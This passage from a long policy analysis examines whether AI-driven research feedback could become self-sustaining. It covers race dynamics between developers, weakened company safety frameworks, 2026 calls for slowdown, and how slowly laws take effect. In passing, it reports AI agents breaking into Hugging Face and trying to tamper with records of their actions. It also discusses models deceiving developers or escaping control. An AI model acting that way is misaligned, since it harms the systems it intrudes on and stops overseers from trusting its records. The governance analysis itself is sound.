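Even if OpenAI's acceleration is entirely real, it is weak evidence of feedback, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and only in smaller part to automation. OpenAI does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and that a rush of AI discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But it still describes AI as a minor cause of its acceleration, whereas METR considers AI the main cause of Anthropic's.

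### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A speed-up caused by AI can still fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold given earlier, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from the condition r × x × y > 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r, the returns to research, to 1 and x, the effect of software efficiency on capability, to 6.5. So y, the effect of capability on research effort, has to satisfy

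y > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, the gain per point was

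4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. This uses the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, which describes a different model, Mythos Preview. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% per point.

With the 9% figure, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. An initial 1% improvement leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback of this strength could more than double the pace of progress while the numbers of people and chips keep growing, but progress would not keep accelerating without that growth. METR's finding that Anthropic improves twice as fast is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold.

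The threshold itself is uncertain, because it depends on r. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| r | Basis for this value | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The slow example in the section on the growth equation | 19% |
| 1.0 | Software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year | 15% |
| 1.4 | Average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields | 11% |
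| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models | 8% |
| 2.1 | Inputs triple each year, but efficiency grows tenfold | 7% |

The tenfold figure is one of the published estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it covers all stages of training. In the last two rows, a 9% gain would already be enough, so the claim that feedback was still too weak depends on a cautious choice of r as well as on the productivity figure. If the fourfold gain is exaggerated, as everyone involved suspects, the claim is better supported, because a 4% gain is too small in every row.

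The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If, for example, productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over the last four would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's report on Anthropic, and the newer evidence makes strong feedback more likely. At the threshold where feedback becomes self-sustaining, research effort doubles about every 4.5 points. Anthropic's staff said in October that their productivity had doubled within a few months. If they were right, and research effort had doubled as well, a rise of fewer than 4.5 points over those months would put the feedback above the threshold. But the productivity claim comes from polls that METR considered very weak evidence, and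 a company's research effort also depends on its supply of compute. Feedback close to the threshold is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is above the threshold.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects.

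Participants disagreed about what comes next, and researchers at frontier developers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The developers' staff know more about the newest systems, but their companies also attract people who expect rapid progress. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI capable of research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. One reason participants gave for keeping it internal was that compute used to serve customers is not available for research.

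The sample probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people and 25 accepted. It found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through personal recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence in this section existed.

Forecasts from the same period were fairly cautious. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Skilled forecasters without AI expertise gave 8%. The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised some close observers. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

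### The missing data

Three kinds of company data would do most to settle whether the feedback can sustain itself.

The first is how each developer divides its research spending among staff, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues need these shares to work out how fast research effort has grown, because each input counts in proportion to what the company spends on it. Suppose that staff and experiments each tripled in a year while compute for AI researchers grew 100-fold. Total effort would have roughly tripled if AI researchers accounted for 1% of spending, and grown about sixfold if they accounted for 20%. If software efficiency also tripled, r would be 0.97 and the threshold 16% per point in the first case, compared with 0.61 and 25% in the second. Anthropic disclosed in September that safety work received about 6% of its research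 compute in a sample week, but that figure doesn't show how spending was divided among these inputs.

Developers also know how fast their software is becoming more efficient, while outsiders have to infer it from the compute used to train each model. Companies have published little about that compute since 2024. Estimates of the efficiency gains range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and that difference is enough to move the threshold from 15% to 7%.

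AI's contribution to discoveries is the hardest thing to measure. Lines of code and hours of running time are poor measures of what share of important technical advances AI systems produced, or of how much further a team gets with a better model. A developer could measure the effect of a better model by randomly assigning teams to the new model or the old one and comparing their results. The experiments with random compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill want would be expensive. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

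## Why competing firms find it hard to slow down

A developer that pauses alone keeps paying for chips it ordered a year or more in advance, while its customers and investors can move to a rival with a newer model. A long pause would also undercut Anthropic's message to investors that it needs recursive self-improvement to keep up.

The faster its rivals are improving, the further behind a company falls if it pauses alone. If a rival keeps improving at today's pace, a three-month pause puts the company three months behind. If the rival has automated its research and improves ten times as fast, the same pause puts the company behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A company that pauses alone therefore loses the most ground when the reasons for pausing are strongest.

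Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would also achieve little, because it would mostly change which company leads. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This assumes that the others would continue at full speed. They might slow down somewhat, because developers learn from one another's models and papers and would have less to copy if a leader stopped.

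### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced this problem to a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a level of ability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
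3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Only the winner's caution affects the outcome. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

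If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start with a caution of 0.8, and neither knows its own ability or the other's, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.8 to that team, the chance that its AI works, so the extra percentage point adds 0.008 to its expected payoff. But its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. This matters only in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so it subtracts 0.005.

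The team gains more than it loses by cutting caution, and the other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until the gain has also fallen to 0.005, at a caution of 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, although both teams would have preferred a safer race.

For n teams in this state of ignorance, the equilibrium is

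caution = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same small cut in caution costs 0.002 instead of 0.005. The teams cut until their caution is 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. More rivals make each team more reckless because its own precautions are less likely to matter.

A larger µ reduces the danger, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when differences in ability mostly decide the race. Two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 would take full precautions.

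### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Now suppose both teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a caution of 0.5, the other team could win with a caution just below 0.3. At maximum enmity it would do so, because it would prefer an almost 30% chance of a safe win to its rival's success. The leader therefore has to lower its caution to 0.2, so that the other team could win only by giving up all precautions.

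At maximum enmity, the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If two teams' abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third and the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to a sixth and the average chance of disaster rises to five-sixths.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

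| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams can lower it in one case, when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

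Frontier developers in 2026 resemble teams that know one another's abilities, since each can test its rivals' released models. Keeping more secrets would not necessarily help, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy gets in the way of the trust teams need to agree on anything. They think reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared discoveries, or encouraging teams to merge would help more.

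### What the model leaves out

The percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model also omits several things that would make a company more careful.

Liability is one way to make teams more cautious. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, and e and µ at 1, equilibrium caution rises from 0.2 to 0.7 if a team that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty as large as the prize. But the penalty has to be credible. A bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to enforce the penalty.

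In the model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, customers may prefer a safer product, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible developer. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. These pressures give companies more reason to fix faults that customers notice than to guard against a rare disaster inside the laboratory.

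The model only partly accounts for losses that everyone shares. A disaster hurts all the teams, but at an enmity of 1 it is no worse for them than a rival's success. A chief executive who believes that AI could kill everyone presumably considers that far worse than coming second, so the rows with lower enmity may be more realistic. Even then, the danger remains if the executive underestimates the risk from the company's own system.

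The teams also choose how cautious to be only once and cannot make agreements. Real companies have accidents along the way, can lose their reputation over them, and can change course before the race ends.

### What the companies promise about automated research

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model develops them. Anthropic last updated its policy in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026. All three have thresholds for automated AI research.

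| Company | Threshold | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress in a way likely to continue accelerating | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and public risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
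| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | High security, and a safety review before release or high-risk internal use |
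| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, and very high security, which the whole field would have to adopt |

Only OpenAI promises to halt development. Google DeepMind's review applies before a release or a high-risk internal use, but explicitly exempts further development, even though an intelligence explosion could take place almost entirely during that stage.

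Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years' normal progress in one, and a doubling of researchers' productivity would not count. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, capability would rise as if the company had used nine times as much compute. At twice the pace, it would rise in a year as if the company had used 81 times as much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests the company was close to this threshold. But METR measured only well-defined tasks, and Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest extended period in which AI contributed little. Whether it has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on judgement.

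The companies make that judgement themselves. The essay *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* points out that OpenAI uses outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. It suggests a simpler trigger, halting development once AI can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months. Two months is somewhat arbitrary, as the essay acknowledges, but outsiders could at least check whether AI had reached that threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment with the same name as the policy it reviews, also finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

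### How the promises became weaker

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the company dropped its commitment to pause, shortly before it might have had to keep it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's explanation is that the risk to society depends on all developers together, so making one company's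 models safe is not enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

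Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the dangerous case in the race model. The promise to be careful while ahead matches the model almost exactly, since a leader in the model can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead despite a high risk across the industry, if the decision rests mainly on Anthropic's own contribution to that risk being small.

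In July, Anthropic also narrowed the threshold. It decided not to count a case where AI makes progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are drying up. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable way to define an accelerating loop, but it means AI could take over much of the research without the company reaching this part of the threshold.

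The other two companies have also made their promises conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind may relax its recommended security if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker protection. Each condition makes sense for a single company, but if all the developers adopt such conditions, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone.

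### A company that did slow down alone

A promise to halt development came closest to being tested in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt at the "Critical" level for hacking. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have passed that level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached it.

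OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Extra monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models needed to run. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

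So a company can slow down alone despite competition. But OpenAI slowed down only after a serious accident, and its main training pause lasted two weeks. The halt was also partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. At the same time, the company began rewriting the framework that contained the promise, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it published new safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

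A two-week pause is short compared with the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Nothing in OpenAI's conduct shows that a company would delay that long on its own.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

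In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release. Later that month, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

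The calls became more specific in September, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company strongly expected current progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. He wanted developers to keep working on safeguards and to coordinate slowdowns where necessary, and he thought voluntary company frameworks might have to become mandatory standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

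In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do, with independent assessments and common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acts, OpenAI would support state laws, including four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse.

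That same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay on 12 September. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of autonomous agents. By 2026 the models' failures gave researchers something to study, so extra time would be more useful.

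Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one without waiting for other firms. It would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety measures and report incidents. Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

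Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for slower AI development, but none of the three had agreed to stop. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He called for companies to take enough time to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

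On 21 September OpenAI also proposed international technical standards, partly because countries that act alone face the same problem as companies that do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI did not intend the standards as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval. Each government would decide whether to write them into law. In the same announcement, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI reaffirmed its goal of building an automated AI researcher.

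### Whether the warnings serve the companies

There are good reasons to be suspicious of warnings from AI executives. By the time Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times. Critics have long dismissed such warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might endanger the world implies that it is powerful. A reputation for caution also helps attract customers and staff who worry about AI.

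Rules could also protect companies that are already ahead. A large developer can afford audits and secure data centres more easily than a new one can, and a general slowdown would keep the current leaders in front. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and should not entrench them. This limit would spare most start-ups, but the rules would apply to a challenger as soon as it came close to catching up.

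The companies' calls for a slowdown have also required little of them so far. Anthropic's offer to pause has no effect until someone builds a system for checking on rivals. METR's study found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and the study continued for almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay. Progress might have been faster still without the new precautions, but nobody outside the company can tell.

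However, self-interest does not prove that the warnings are insincere, because in the race model even selfish teams would benefit from a rule that binds them all. In the earlier example with µ = 1 and e = 1, the two teams settle on a caution of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its position is worth 0.25. If a rule forced both to take full precautions, each would still win half the time, but its AI would always work, which would double the value of its position to 0.5.

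Without the rule, neither team could take those precautions without risking its position. If one team kept its caution at 1 and the other cut its caution to 0.8, the less cautious team would win 68% of the time. Its position would be worth 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54, while the more cautious team's would drop to 0.32. A company can therefore race as hard as its rivals and still sincerely want a law that slows everyone down.

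A company that only wanted good publicity could make the same request, so the request is weak evidence either way. The details of a proposal reveal more, because a sincere company should accept rules that take away its advantages. OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules meets that test better than its proposal for international standards that governments can ignore. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise of access for outside evaluators is also a real concession if the evaluators can publish what they find and the companies wait when the evaluators object.

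The companies may not be able to agree to slow down even if they all want to. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and The Business Times noted that it was unclear whether regulators would allow companies to coordinate the pace of development. The American companies also face strong Chinese competitors. A US law would solve the coordination problem among companies in the United States, but they would still have to compete with rivals abroad. That gives them a reason to ask for international rules too, and an excuse to keep going until those rules exist.

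## How long laws take compared with how fast AI could improve

A law that bound every developer would keep the careful ones from falling behind. But legislators have to pass it, and then someone has to set up an office and work out how to check that companies comply. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted rules for frontier developers, and the dates show roughly how long this takes.

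| Law | Proposed | Passed | Enacted | Duties begin | Months from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | 19 December 2025, rewritten 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 21 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | February 2026 | 21 May 2026 (Senate) | 6 July 2026 | Some on 1 January 2027, audits on 1 January 2028 | 23 (audits) |
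| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | 79 |

California's law on frontier AI models took almost two years to take effect, counting from the introduction of the state's first bill. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which was broader, a year before lawmakers passed SB 53. California looks fastest if the count starts with SB 53, whose duties began within a year of 7 January 2025, the date given for the bill in AGORA's *California SB 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

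New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in less than three months, according to the dates in BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, but Governor Kathy Hochul took another six to sign it. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also delayed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after signing, to January 2027.

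Illinois was able to copy from both. Legislators introduced a first version in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. Digital Policy Alert records that Senator Mary Edly-Allen put a later version into SB 315, originally an unrelated lending bill, in May. The Senate passed it ten days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, but they don't have to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the later date gives companies time to build compliance programmes.

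The European Union took far longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The duties for these models began in August 2025, three weeks after the EU published a code of practice on how to meet them. Under the original timetable, fines could not begin until a year later.

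The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the EU wanted technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be in place before enforcement began. The law changing the date appeared only nine days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. These rules concern how businesses use AI more than how developers build it, but after two years in force, the standards, guidelines and authorities needed to apply them were still not all in place.

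### What the laws require inside a company

The three state laws have nearly the same core. Their strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of a model. They must review the risks before they use a model "extensively internally", and normally have to send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. New York and Illinois adopted the same duties, but they give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

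Only Illinois requires yearly outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must get access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, but doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the bill, points out in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards exist.

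None of these laws explicitly requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, or how fast its models are improving. They define a catastrophic risk as a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. An intelligence explosion could lead to such an incident, but a company could automate all its research without causing such an incident.

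Even a serious escape might not qualify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they caused no known injuries. Without injuries or enormous damage, an incident qualifies only if a model deceived its developer to get round the controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and made a catastrophe materially more likely. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, so an incident like this might qualify. But the agents were taking hacking tests at the time, and lawyers could argue about most parts of the definition.

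### Why an acceleration could begin out of sight

Product law usually places duties on a company once it puts a product on the market. But a company can automate AI research without selling anything. As soon as its newest model is good enough, the company can use it to develop the next one, and customers might never see either model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the rules in the EU, California and New York, and a proposed US federal law, could each miss some internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI systems inside the company. When a company releases a model, users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors can notice problems, but they have no access to an internal model. Internal models may also be more dangerous, because companies often give their own researchers versions that refuse nothing, and may let these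 models edit code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

It is often unclear when the duties begin. California and New York don't define "extensive" internal use, and staff can gradually go from testing a model to using it daily without anyone deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act should cover a company that uses AI to build its next commercial model, because the Act's research exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. No court has settled the limits of that exemption.

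Internal systems also change between checks. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, but the company decides whether any change was big enough to disclose. Quarterly summaries would become less useful as progress accelerated. At ten times today's pace, even the 15 days California allows for reporting an incident would be long enough for as much progress as AI now makes in five months.

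The hardest problem is how little regulators can find out. Companies send summaries without the test results behind them, and neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify the summaries. In the EU, developers have to submit a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. Authorities can sometimes demand more, but they have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York will keep a register of large frontier developers, but it won't show what systems they run. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

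Employees can fill part of the gap. California protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities, and Illinois will do so from January. But this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the employees' work.

### Where the time goes

A new rule goes through roughly six stages before it has any effect.

| Stage | Example | Can governments do it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | METR took 12 weeks to gain access, measure Anthropic's speed-up and publish | Partly, by requiring regular reports |
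| Agreeing that it needs a law | California's governor vetoed one bill and signed a narrower one a year later | Partly, by agreeing what evidence would justify action |
| Drafting | Illinois adapted the laws of two other states | Yes |
| Passing | Eight weeks for the final Illinois text, three years for the EU's Act | Yes |
| Building an agency and test methods | The EU postponed its high-risk rules to allow more time | Mostly |
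| Enforcing | In New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to sue for most penalties | Only the preparation |

Illinois took only eight weeks to pass its law but allowed almost 18 months before the first audits. Legislators elsewhere could probably pass a similar bill quickly, now that they have a model to copy, but the audits would still require trained auditors and a reliable test.

Legislators can do much of this work early. They can pass a law whose stronger duties take effect only after a trigger, a measurable event agreed in advance. Meanwhile, they can pay for staff and tests. Detecting an acceleration is harder to do early because nobody can observe one before it starts. Test methods also go out of date. A test that today's best models pass easily will reveal little about their successors, so an agency that prepares early has to keep revising its work.

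Enforcement may be weak even when it arrives on time. New York and Illinois cap the main penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent about $3 million on compute every hour and a half in the first half of 2026. A company that expected to win the race by breaking the rules would have little reason to fear such a fine, though it might worry more about a public lawsuit.

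### The two clocks

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the central growth estimate worked out earlier, a fully automated laboratory would need about 17 months to make its software progress ten times as fast.

So if a developer had automated all its research on the day Pritzker signed, it would have reached that speed about three weeks before it had to arrange its first audit. The audit report would come later still, because the audit would take time and the company would then have 30 days to publish the report.

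No developer had automated all its research by that day, and the 17-month figure depends on uncertain exponents. The table counts both the law's timetable and software progress from 6 July 2026, and shows how far software would have advanced when the audit duty begins. As before, r is the returns to research, and λ measures how much extra researchers help.

| Assumption | Pace of software progress, compared with the start | Software efficiency, compared with the start |
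|---|---|---|
| Full automation, r about 1.4, λ = 1.4 (central estimate) | More than 10 times | More than 500 times |
| Full automation, r about 1.4, λ = 1 | 3.3 times | 74 times |
| Full automation, r about 1.4, λ = 0.5 | 1.6 times | 26 times |
| Progress continues at its present pace | The same | 16 times |
| Full automation, r = 0.8 | 0.6 times | 10 times |

If progress continues at its present pace, software efficiency will double every 4.5 months. That means four doublings, or a 16-fold gain, before the audits begin, and new chips would add to it. Even at this pace, auditors would be looking at systems well beyond those lawmakers had in mind. But because the pace would stay constant, the state would have time to see how the law worked and amend it. Passing another bill in eight weeks would take less than half the time software efficiency takes to double.

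In the central estimate, the delay does far more damage if legislators start late. Suppose they waited until progress had doubled in speed, about nine months after full automation. Progress would be ten times as fast less than eight months later. If legislators followed Illinois's timetable, with eight weeks to pass a bill and 18 months to prepare, the audits would begin about a year too late.

The same delay does no harm if it ends before the acceleration begins. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and full automation comes no sooner, the Illinois audit requirement will already have been in force for two months. The audits would still only check paperwork about safety, with no power to slow the research, but the state would at least have auditors who knew the company.

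### Powers that act faster

Presidents can act more quickly than legislatures. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of very large models. The order used an existing defence law, so Congress did not have to vote. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois later adopted the same compute threshold. But President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, so the reporting requirement lasted about a year.

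New York's law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting duties by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. The office could probably use this power to demand figures on automated research, but not to halt the research.

Two bills in Congress would let federal officials order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Mother Jones. But the order would take effect only as quickly as the company could carry it out. Casper told the magazine that he knew of no public evidence that AI companies had held anything like a fire drill, and that nobody outside the companies knows whether they could shut down their frontier models completely.

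Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans for several emergencies that extreme AI progress could cause, including a loss of control, international instability and a sudden shock to jobs. Such plans would save time, but officials would still need the legal authority to carry them out. Powers that officials can use quickly are also easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

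### What could happen if federal law overrides the states

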